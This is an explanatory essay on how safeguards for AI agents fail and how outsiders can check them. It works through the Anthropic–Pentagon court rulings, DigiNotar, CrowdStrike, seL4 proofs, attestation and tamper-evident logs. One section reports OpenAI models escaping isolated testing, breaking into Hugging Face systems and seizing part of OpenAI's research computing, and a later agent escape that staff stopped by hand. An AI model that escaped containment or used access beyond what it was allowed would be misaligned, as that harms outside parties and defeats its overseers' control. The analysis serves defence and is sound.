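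On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation, two to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the definition requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training. On the point about unchangeable models, it said the Pentagon has to adopt new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

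The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public advocacy. But in the California case, the government had said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Signing the "any lawful use" term would not have addressed that fear, so it is harder to see the refusal as the whole explanation.

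The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have read "manipulate" to cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its July 2025 agreement. Lin's orders have reduced that loss, but a smaller company might reasonably not insist on any limit the Pentagon dislikes.

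Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

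### What the public could read

For most of this dispute, people outside the government and the companies could not read the agreements. The official announcements in 2025 gave few details. In March 2026 the public knew OpenAI's terms only from the passages OpenAI chose to publish. Tillipman could not tell from those passages what kind of contract the agreement was, and so could not say which remedies OpenAI had.

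The Intercept, a news organisation, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get more information about the agreements. The government released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, and The Intercept published its findings on 8 September 2026, about fourteen months after the first agreements. The documents show a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale. For example, all four July 2025 agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

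Anthropic's lawsuit revealed more about its negotiations than either side had volunteered, because the government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket, including the emails between Amodei and Michael. No comparable record exists for Google's talks. The Intercept's documents include one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

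## How each of the three fails

In the Pentagon dispute, officials worried that a vendor's safeguard would fail closed, stopping work when something went wrong. Critics worried instead that the limits on surveillance would fail open, so that work would continue without those limits, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Failing closed and failing open

Suppose the database that holds the invoice firm's list of approved accounts crashes one morning. If the payment service refuses every payment it can't check, it fails closed, and about 40 invoices worth $80,000 go unpaid that day. If it lets payments through unchecked, it fails open, and any fraudster who has sent a false invoice gets paid along with the suppliers. (All figures for the firm are invented.)

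If late payment carries a 1 per cent penalty, a day's stoppage costs the firm $800. Failing open for a day would cost the same if 1 per cent of the money went astray. If crashes happen at random, a firm with very little fraud might therefore do better on average to keep paying. But a fraudster who can crash the database will do it just before sending a batch of false invoices, and could then take much more than 1 per cent. Attackers can also exploit failing closed, since someone who only wants to hurt the firm can crash the database to stop its payments.

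Sometimes stopping is clearly worse. An electric lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails, even though a burglar could take advantage of it. An autopilot should keep flying when nothing else can fly the plane.

When a safeguard fails closed, someone soon complains, as happens when a genuine supplier is left off the approved list, but a safeguard that fails open can go unnoticed for months. Staff who face frequent stoppages may also switch the check off or find a way round it, so that a system designed to fail closed ends up failing open.

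### An isolation failure at OpenAI

OpenAI runs some tests of its models on systems isolated from the internet. In 2026 this isolation failed because of a flaw in a component that the designers had trusted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and a security alert 54 days later, on 19 July, led to the full discovery.

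The failure was small at first. OpenAI's timeline lists no damage outside the company until July, when the models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models later gained control of part of OpenAI's research computing. OpenAI could rebuild its systems and replace stolen passwords, but it couldn't undo the models' access to private data at Hugging Face.

OpenAI could have recognised the problem much earlier. One of its teams saw instances of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant those instances were. Staff repaired the affected service by 8 July, and the models got back online the same day.

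OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes the company made in response. OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that one compromised component should not be enough to give a model internet access. It also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

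The 30-minute rule makes the system fail closed when staff are unsure, which has drawbacks. OpenAI halted many research jobs until it could move them to safer systems, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

A second incident on 20 September tested some of these changes. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after an agent's first successful contact with an outside service. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

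Detection had improved greatly, but the automatic stop had failed open. At the invoice agent's pace over an eight-hour working day, a fault that lasted from 26 May to 19 July would expose about $3.1 million in payments. One that lasted as long as the September incident would expose about $27,000. A working automatic stop could have reduced the $27,000 to about $2,000, the amount the agent pays out in 12 minutes.

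OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. In November it announced that training now runs without internet access and that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects a connection. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The September failure is a good reason to keep testing the automatic stop.

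### An issuer of web certificates

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued web certificates, digital files that let a browser check whether it has reached the real google.com or an impostor. Browsers keep a list of trusted issuers, and browser makers generally require an issuer to pass outside audits before they add it. DigiNotar had therefore been audited, and it vouched for websites to people who had never heard of it.

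According to *Black Tulip*, the report of the official investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued a first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it knew about, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

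On 28 August someone publicly posted a false certificate for Google's sites that DigiNotar had not revoked. Attackers had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had taken 32 days to detect the intruder, and the public learned of the breach 40 days later.

Until then, browsers had accepted any certificate from DigiNotar unless the company had revoked it, and the company could revoke only the false certificates it had found. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 but couldn't rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates, and someone had tampered with the logs on them. Some false certificates might have been impossible to tell from real ones.

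The remedy was to fail closed, with security standards requiring DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected servers and browser makers to remove the company from their lists. This protected users in Iran, but it also cut off honest websites that had paid for genuine certificates. It affected certificates the Dutch government used for online services as well, and DigiNotar went bankrupt.

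DigiNotar's auditors either missed or tolerated serious weaknesses. iTnews reported in *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* that the company lacked basic security controls. Its network had separate zones, but Hoogstraaten and colleagues found many firewall exceptions that let traffic pass between them.

A certificate for an AI system would usually fail less noticeably, because no software checks it before each use. If a certification company withdrew the invoice vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the agent would keep paying invoices, and the firm might not find out until it next asked for a copy. The firm could avoid this by requiring the vendor to report a suspension within a day.

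AI certificates could also fail closed if buyers' rules depended on them. Suppose a bank may use only certified vendors, and the company that certified 200 of them loses its accreditation for faking audits. The bank would have to drop every vendor it uses from that group, including the sound ones, or make exceptions for vendors whose audits it no longer trusts. It could prepare by setting a rule that gives affected vendors a few months to get a new audit and limits them to low-risk work in the meantime.

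### Promises that fail slowly

A contract usually fails open. If the invoice vendor stops testing new models, the agent keeps running even though the contract still requires the tests. The dispute, and perhaps a partial repayment, come only after the harm. The breach can also stay hidden for years, as it did in the Cambridge Analytica case.

A contract can instead fail closed if it lets one party suspend or end the service, the power that worried the Pentagon. If the invoice vendor cut off the agent during a dispute over fees, the firm would need clerks to pay about 40 invoices a day. A term requiring the vendor to keep the service running for 60 days after notice would give the firm time to find a replacement.

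Contracts do best on recoverability when the loss is financial. If the agent sends $20,000 to the wrong account and the vendor repays it within a month, the firm ends up nearly where it started. The same payment would do little for someone whose medical records the agent had published.

A breach of contract often harms one customer at a time, but a fault in a shared product can harm many at once and leave the vendor unable to pay every claim in full. Suppose the vendor has 50 customers and $1 million in assets, and a faulty model costs each customer $100,000. The vendor can pay a single claim in full, but if all 50 customers claim and share the $1 million equally, each recovers at most $20,000. A court ruling can also weaken many claims at once. If one court decides that an indemnity excludes fraud by outsiders, every customer whose contract has the same wording has a weaker claim.

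### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed computers around the world, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's customers had a built-in constraint, an outside examination and a contract, and still suffered one of the largest computer failures in history.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks. Part of it is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can see almost everything and where a fault can stop the whole machine. Windows normally loads a kernel driver only if it has a valid digital signature. Microsoft had tested and signed Falcon's driver.

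The driver also read content files that described new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike could send these out several times a day without putting them through Microsoft's tests, because a full round of testing might make the protection arrive too late. CrowdStrike checked the files with its own software. On 19 July a bug in that software let through a file that made the driver look for a 21st item in a list of 20.

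After CrowdStrike's check failed open, Windows failed closed. Windows halts the computer when a driver in the kernel reads memory it shouldn't, to prevent worse damage. Many computers reloaded the driver each time they restarted and crashed again. For an airline, using the previous day's attack descriptions for a few hours would have been much safer than having no computers. CrowdStrike could have designed the driver to reject a bad file and keep using the last good one, but it would then also have needed an alarm to warn people when their protection was outdated.

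Microsoft's signature was accurate throughout, because the driver was the one Microsoft had tested and nobody had tampered with it. But the signature covered only the driver, not the files that changed what the driver did, so a customer who took it as evidence that Falcon as a whole was safe had misunderstood it. An audit of the invoice agent would have the same gap if it covered the software but not the instructions that the vendor rewrites every week.

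CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this helped only the computers that hadn't yet received it. In many cases someone had to start an affected machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99 per cent would have waited an hour longer for protection against new attacks, which seems acceptable for most updates.

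The contracts became relevant after the outage. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* put the airline's claimed losses at $550 million. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that a CrowdStrike lawyer said the company's liability should be less than $10 million. If he is right, Delta can recover less than 2 per cent of what it says it lost.

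Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, alleging that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error and that CrowdStrike didn't release the update in stages. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused help. The two sides therefore disagree about both the cap and how much of the loss CrowdStrike caused.

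In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that she dismissed others, including product liability. The gross negligence claim probably matters most, because courts are often less willing to apply a liability cap to gross negligence than to ordinary mistakes. But the judge acknowledged the cap, and she allowed the claim under a lenient test used early in a case. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that the claim rests on an alleged "confidential relationship", which courts rarely recognise between two businesses.

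According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the parties in the case were still exchanging evidence when the company filed its annual report in March 2026. No court had decided whether the cap applied to Delta's losses, almost 20 months after the outage.

Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike. A federal court dismissed their lawsuit against it in June 2025, and their appeal was pending in March 2026. Delta's customers may do better against the airline, since Caulder (2026) reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* that a judge had revived some of their claims.

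Some companies may have recovered more than Delta. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer, which has a financial interest in the dispute, refuses to pay on the grounds that third parties have already fully compensated the airline.

CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage and related matters over two financial years, after insurance. It called its settlement offers to customers "immaterial" and said insurance would cover them entirely. It also gave customers "commitment packages", which it counts separately. It seems that the outage was costly for CrowdStrike but that direct compensation accounted for little of the cost.

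Customers also did not leave in large numbers, as far as CrowdStrike's revenue shows. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports revenue of $1.39 billion for the three months to April 2026, up 26 per cent on a year earlier. Acquisitions may account for some of that growth, and the company says the outage has hurt its sales and is likely to keep doing so. Still, a vendor that is hard to replace may have less to fear from angry customers than the invoice vendor does.

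The technical repairs address several parts of graceful failure. CrowdStrike said after the outage that it would release content files in stages and give customers more control over when they install them. Microsoft began redesigning Windows so that security software could run outside the kernel, where a crash would normally stop only that program. In June 2025 it said security companies would get a private preview the next month. It also developed a way to send repairs to computers that can't start normally. However, attackers may find security software easier to switch off when it runs outside the kernel.

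### Comparing the failures

The table compares how the three sources of assurance tend to fail. A particular safeguard may do much better or worse than its row suggests.

| Source of assurance | Size of the first loss | Detection lag | Spread | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in constraint | Anything from one action to all that the system can reach | Usually short if it fails closed; 54 days when OpenAI's isolation failed open | Every system with the same faulty component | Engineers can often repair the mechanism quickly, but not always the harm |
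| Audit or certificate | Depends on what people trusted the certified thing to do | Often long: 32 days at DigiNotar and 40 more before the public knew; at least five years for Infineon's chips | Everyone who relies on the same issuer or certified product | Slow, because a new examination takes time and withdrawal can also stop sound services |
| Contract | The whole loss, before any repayment | Short for a missing payment; possibly endless for a skipped test | Often one customer, but all of them if the vendor goes bankrupt | Good for modest sums of money; poor for large losses, privacy or lost time |

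The table doesn't give a single ranking because no one way of combining its four parts suits everyone. Suppose the invoice firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault in its payment check that diverts a month's payments, about $1.67 million. That costs an average of $16,700 a year. If the agent instead sends one payment in every thousand to the wrong account, the cost is $20,000 a year. The rare fault is cheaper on average, but a firm with $1 million in reserve might not survive it, while it could pay for the steady errors indefinitely.

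The design of a safeguard can also matter more than its type. A payment check that refuses unknown accounts and a security driver are both technical mechanisms, but an error in the check might delay one supplier's payment by a day, while an error in the driver can halt 8.5 million computers.

The ranking also depends on who bears the loss. Delta may eventually recover some money under its contract, but its passengers can't use it. No payment or new certificate could restore the privacy of someone in Iran whose email an attacker read in August 2011, so earlier detection would have helped that person far more than any remedy.

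## What an outsider can check

The people in Iran whose traffic attackers intercepted in 2011 could not inspect DigiNotar's servers. Most people who depend on a safeguard are in a similar position and must judge it by what its owner lets them see.

An outsider needs to know whether the safeguard exists, whether it covers the version of the system now in use, and whether it has the intended effect. The invoice firm might ask whether the payment service checks account numbers, whether every payment still goes through that check after last night's update, and whether the check keeps money from reaching fraudsters.

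Showing that a check exists doesn't make up for poor evidence of what it covers. Microsoft's signature on CrowdStrike's driver was genuine, but it didn't cover the file that crashed the computers. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule for interpreting tests that also applies here: a claim about a deployed system is no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. If the firm is 99 per cent sure that the check exists, 60 per cent sure that it covers the current version and 95 per cent sure that it works, it can't be more than 60 per cent sure that all three are true.

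Built-in constraints can provide the strongest evidence of effect, because engineers can sometimes prove what a mechanism will do, but an outsider may struggle to confirm that the mechanism is running. Certificates are easy to find and their scope is usually easy to read, but they are much weaker evidence of effect. A contract can cover versions the vendor hasn't built yet, though the customer may never learn whether the vendor complied.

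### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4, the microkernel that confined Alhindi's invoice team, is open source, and so are its proofs. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C code. Rechecking it takes far less effort, because a computer does the work. An outsider therefore doesn't have to trust the people who wrote the proof, whereas someone who reads an audit report has to trust the auditor.

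The central proof compares the kernel's code with a specification, a precise description of what the kernel should do. For some versions, a further proof covers the machine code that the processor runs. If B stands for the set of things each can do, the proofs together show that

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification).

The kernel therefore never does anything that the specification rules out. Other proofs show that, under the specification, a program can't read or change data without permission. The designer still has to set the permissions correctly. If the designer gives two programs that should be separate permission to write to each other's memory, the kernel will allow it.

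These results depend on conditions, most of which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. People have reviewed this code by hand.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, such as some network cards, are absent or behave properly.
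- The proof that secrets don't leak excludes timing channels, through which one program learns about another from how long something takes.
- The kernel uses a single processor core, as Heiser notes.

The record of seL4 suggests that outsiders should look hardest at what a proof assumes or doesn't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every kind of unverified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical flaw that could crash even verified configurations on older Arm processors, because it lay in an operation that the proofs assume to be correct. Anthropic later reported further problems in parts that the proofs don't cover, according to the Foundation's *seL4 News*.

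In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that a downloaded seL4 kernel is not necessarily verified, because the proofs apply only to certain configurations. Alhindi's prototype, for example, used a debugging build on an emulated 64-bit Arm computer, with a scheduler that gives each agent a fixed budget of processor time. The seL4 project finished its security proofs for 64-bit Arm in 2026, but in July it was still working on the proof for that scheduler on those processors. The software that sets up the agents' permissions also lacked a complete proof.

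The prototype's limits may still work well. The kernel refused every forbidden call in the AgentDojo tests, but these test results don't give a buyer as much assurance as the proofs do.

Smaller pieces of software could come with similar evidence. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) proposes packaging an agent's add-on scripts with evidence that they stay within their declared permissions. The software that runs the agent could recheck this evidence at start-up without trusting whoever produced it. Metere treats the language model as a possible adversary and does not try to verify it.

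### How attestation works

Suppose the invoice vendor ran a fully verified seL4 system on its own servers. The firm could check the proofs itself but couldn't see which kernel the vendor had installed. A hardware-signed attestation of the running software would address this.

The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to show that an agent's answers had gone through a particular published safety filter:

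1. The server loads the filter program into an isolated area and calculates its hash, m, called the measurement.
2. The program runs the developer's agent on the user's request x, applies the filter and produces a response r. It also calculates d = Hash(x, r).
3. The platform signs a report containing m and d with a key that the agent's developer can't obtain.
4. The user's software checks the signature against a certificate that the chip maker or cloud company has published.
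5. The user's software compares m with the measurement of the published program, which anyone can calculate, and recalculates d from the request and response.

The value of m would differ if the developer had changed the filter, and d would differ if someone had altered the response afterwards. Jin and colleagues changed the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the response in another 100, and the user's check detected every change.

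The user's check took about 5 milliseconds. The operator bore most of the cost, because the filter and the agent ran 25 to 38 per cent slower and needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much per hour. That sounds prohibitive, but the larger machine cost only 19 cents an hour, or about $1,700 a year. The invoice vendor could pay this with less than 2 per cent of its annual fee. (All figures for the firm and its vendor are invented.)

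Attestation shows which program runs, not whether it behaves well. One filter that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and the rest could have reached users with valid attestations. A dishonest developer can also study the published filter to find out what it misses. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

The measurement also leaves out anything the program loads later. Jin and colleagues exclude the developer's agent to keep its design secret, but an agent that could run commands inside the protected area might bypass the filter without changing m. The invoice firm would have a similar problem with its list of approved accounts, which changes from week to week. An attestation of the payment service's code would not show which list the service had used unless the signed report also included a hash of the list.

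### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's private AI service, introduced in 2024, has the user's phone automatically check a hash before sending a question. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that process requests too demanding for a phone and delete the user's data after answering. Apple's staff cannot log in remotely to a running server, and only preselected kinds of records can leave it.

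Apple puts the measurements of every software release in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and Apple can't remove an entry without being detected. Before sending a request, a user's phone checks that a server's attested measurements match an entry in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it.

If Apple secretly installed server software that copied users' questions, phones would not send data to those servers. If Apple added the software to the log, phones would accept it, but the entry would remain there for researchers to find. Apple also promises to publish each release within 90 days for researchers to examine. Until then, a phone could send data to software that no outsider has inspected.

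The phone can't check how Apple built the servers. Apple issues the certificates that identify genuine servers, so users still have to trust it not to certify a doctored one. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre.

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three kinds of hardware protection: NVIDIA's for the graphics processors that run the models, Intel's for the main processors, and a Google security chip. Users of these servers depend on more companies than before, but some kinds of cheating would need help from another company because Apple no longer both makes all the hardware and runs the building.

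Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that Google's own service of this kind, Private AI Compute, had added memory that persists between requests. Persistent memory makes checking harder. When a server deletes a request after answering it, the user needs to trust only the software that handled that request. Data that stays on the server may also be accessible to later versions of the software, so someone has to keep checking each new version.

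### When the hardware is the weak point

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signs the report. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some processors that produce these reports, and anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that isn't running. Physical access makes some of these attacks easier. The company that operates a server usually has physical access to it, and is often the party the user wants to check.

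Other weaknesses lie in the hardware and don't involve stolen keys. Heiser notes that physical manipulation or intensive use of certain memory cells can make hardware misbehave, in which case seL4's guarantees no longer hold. Sison (2026) cites tests in which some timing channels on Intel-type and Arm processors were impossible to close. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with an update, but others may last until the owner replaces the machine.

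Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into one of its servers, and tries to limit what the attacker would gain. A phone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, so Apple's equipment can't route a particular person's requests to a compromised server. The attacker might read a small share of requests but couldn't easily choose whose requests to read.

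### What the reader of a certificate can see

A firm that receives the invoice vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably do the basic checks within an hour. The certification company can confirm that it issued the certificate and hasn't withdrawn it. The accreditation body can confirm that it has approved that company to certify against this standard. The firm can check whether the certificate's scope includes the invoice agent. These checks would expose a forged certificate, an unaccredited issuer, or a certificate that covers only the vendor's chatbots.

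Every quarter, Apple publishes a SOC 3 report, a version of SOC 2 for the general public, on its Private Cloud Compute servers. Each report covers the previous 12 months. The auditor examined how Apple sets up the servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information in them, but gave no opinion on Apple's AI services. Someone who heard only that Apple's AI cloud had passed an independent audit might assume that an outsider had checked the AI. The report is still useful because it covers how Apple prepares the servers, which a phone can't check.

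Outsiders will be able to look up more once the postponed requirements of the EU's AI Act apply. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, explain that providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database. But customers won't be able to use the database to repeat a notified body's examination of the technical documents. Verma and colleagues add that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders.

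The evidence behind a certificate usually stays with the examiner and the company. Even an examiner with deep access may be unsure how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and someone who sees only the certificate knows less.

### Seeing a breach without being able to prove it

The invoice firm can read its contract and check whether it covers "the agent and any later version". Its suppliers normally can't read it, even though they depend on the agent to get paid. Outsiders can read terms that a company publishes for all its customers, but The Intercept had to sue to get even redacted documents on the Pentagon's AI agreements.

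Reading a contract doesn't show whether the parties are keeping to it. Suppose the contract requires the vendor to give notice before it changes the model. The agent starts to query invoices that it would have paid a week earlier. The firm suspects a new model, but the vendor replies that it only adjusted some settings. Even if the firm is right, it may have no evidence to show a court.

Attestation could settle the matter if the vendor ran the model on its own attested servers, but it would help less if the vendor rented the model from a developer. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the protected program sent its questions to models that other companies ran. The attestation covered the code that contacted those companies but not the models, so the user had to decide whether to trust them.

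### Logs that nobody can secretly rewrite

An ordinary log is weak evidence against the company that keeps it, because the company can edit it before handing it over. A hash chain makes editing detectable. Each entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Changing an old entry in the log changes its hash and the hash of every later entry. The vendor can send the firm the latest hash each evening without showing it the log. In a dispute, the vendor produces the full log and the firm recalculates the hashes. If the vendor lost the firm's money in June and then added a test record dated March, the recalculated hashes would not match the ones the firm received in March.

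Anthropic (2026) uses hashes in a similar way when its models find flaws in other people's software. It publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, and once it releases the details, outsiders can check them against the hash. The invoice vendor could use the same method to commit to the content of a test report without showing it to competitors.

A hash chain can't stop the vendor from writing false entries or leaving entries out. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) reduces this problem by making protected hardware produce the log. The system first lists the tool calls and other operations that a task should need. A reference monitor compares each of the agent's actions with the list and blocks any that don't match. The system records each action and the monitor's decision in a hash chain, and the hardware signs the result. Several regulators can then check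 the record independently without seeing the model's weights. The attestations added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

Duddu and colleagues assume the chip makers can be trusted and exclude physical attacks from their threat model. They also use a language model to judge whether an action complies with laws such as the EU's data protection rules. An outsider can use the log to verify what that model decided, but not whether the decision was right.

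A log helps in a dispute only if it contains the right information. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) examines whether a third party could later establish which policy applied, whether the safeguard actually ran, and which person or service was responsible for the decision. According to the paper, nobody can infer compliance from such records alone, because the law and human judgement also matter.

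In the earlier example of the skipped tests, where liability is capped at $100,000, suppose a reliable log raises the firm's chance of finding the evidence from 50 to 95 per cent. The firm's overall chance of success then rises from 30 to 57 per cent, and the vendor's expected cost rises to $57,000, still just below the $60,000 it saves by skipping the tests. If the firm's software also checks for a test record whenever the model changes, and this raises the chance of discovery to 95 per cent, the expected cost reaches about $72,000 and keeping the promise becomes cheaper than breaking it.

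### Who can check what

Some of the costs below come from the sources already discussed, and the rest are rough estimates. The cost of checking invoices is based on an assumed two minutes per invoice at $50 an hour.

| What to check | Question | Who can check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4's proofs | Effect | Anyone with the technical skill | Computer time, plus expert work to judge the assumptions |
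| Which program a remote server runs | Existence and coverage | Any user, if the operator offers attestation and publishes the program | About 5 milliseconds for the user; slower responses and dearer machines for the operator |
| Whether the published program protects users | Effect | Security researchers | Days to months of expert work |
| A certificate's status, issuer and scope | Existence and coverage | Anyone with a copy | Probably less than an hour |
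| The evidence behind a certificate | Effect | The examiner, and sometimes an accreditation body or regulator | For anyone else, much of the price of a new audit |
| The terms of a contract | Existence and coverage | The parties, or anyone if the terms are public | A few hours, or a lawyer's fee |
| Whether the vendor kept its promise | Effect | A customer with audit rights, or a court | From a few days' work to years of litigation |
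| Whether someone has altered a log | Whether the evidence is intact | Anyone with the log and an earlier hash | Seconds of computer time |
| Whether the agent paid each invoice correctly | Effect | The firm, using its orders and delivery notes | About $17,000 a year for all 10,000 invoices |

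## Choosing and combining the three

The invoice firm could spend about $17,000 a year on having a clerk check every payment its agent makes, or put that money towards a better-audited vendor or a stronger contract. (All figures for the firm and its vendor are invented.) Economists have studied a similar choice between making people pay for harm they cause and making them follow safety rules beforehand.

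### When liability works and when rules work better

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that affect this choice:

- Who understands the risk. Liability leaves safety decisions to the party that might cause the harm. That makes sense for the invoice vendor, which probably knows its agent better than any regulator does.
- Whether that party can pay. A vendor with $150,000 has little more to fear from a loss of $1.67 million than from one of $150,000.
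- Whether anyone is likely to sue. The firm will notice missing money, but a supplier whose bank details leak may never find out where the leak was.
- What administration costs. A lawsuit costs nothing unless something goes wrong, whereas an audit costs money every year.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) sets out the problem mathematically. Let x be what a vendor spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm. The best level of spending minimises x + p(x)h. A vendor that worries only about lawsuits instead minimises

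x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where q is the chance that it has to answer for the harm and y is its assets, or its liability cap if that is lower.

Suppose a vendor spending x dollars a year on testing has a 1,000/x chance of causing the firm to lose a month's payments ($1.67 million). The table shows how much a vendor that cares only about money would spend.

| What the vendor expects after a loss | Spending on testing | Yearly chance of the loss |
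|---|---|---|
| Certain to pay all of it | $41,000 | 2.4% |
| 30% chance of paying all of it | $22,000 | 4.5% |
| 30% chance of paying, with a $100,000 cap | $5,500 | 18% |

A certificate that required $20,000 of testing would cut the capped vendor's figure from 18 per cent to 5 per cent. The contract would then add nothing, because it gives the vendor no reason to spend more than the certificate requires. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that minimum standards for AI can become a ceiling in this way. But a vendor with no cap, ample assets and a 60 per cent chance of having to pay would spend about $32,000 with or without this certificate.

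Shavell found that combining rules and liability is generally best when liability gives some incentive but not enough. Rules alone are inefficient because they treat everyone alike. If a vendor's only customer were a florist with $10,000 of invoices a month, $3,200 of testing would be enough, but the certificate would still require $20,000. If liability makes riskier vendors do more, the required minimum can be lower.

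In the model, Shavell first assumes that vendors know their own risks, then considers a regulator that knows something the parties don't. In that case, rules can correct for the parties' underestimates of risk. An examiner who has seen the same fault at ten vendors might know more about it than the eleventh vendor does.

### Matching the safeguard to the harm

Shavell compared two tools, but the conditions also help in choosing among built-in constraints, certificates and contracts.

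A built-in constraint is the best choice for irreversible harm that engineers can describe exactly. It works even if the vendor is bankrupt or the injured person never learns of the harm. Certification is better suited to an organisation's slow-changing practices, such as testing each new model before release. A contract works best when money can repair the harm and the party that promised to pay is easy to identify and can afford it.

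| Risk to the invoice firm | Main safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an account that isn't on the approved list | Constraint | The rule is exact, and stolen money is hard to recover |
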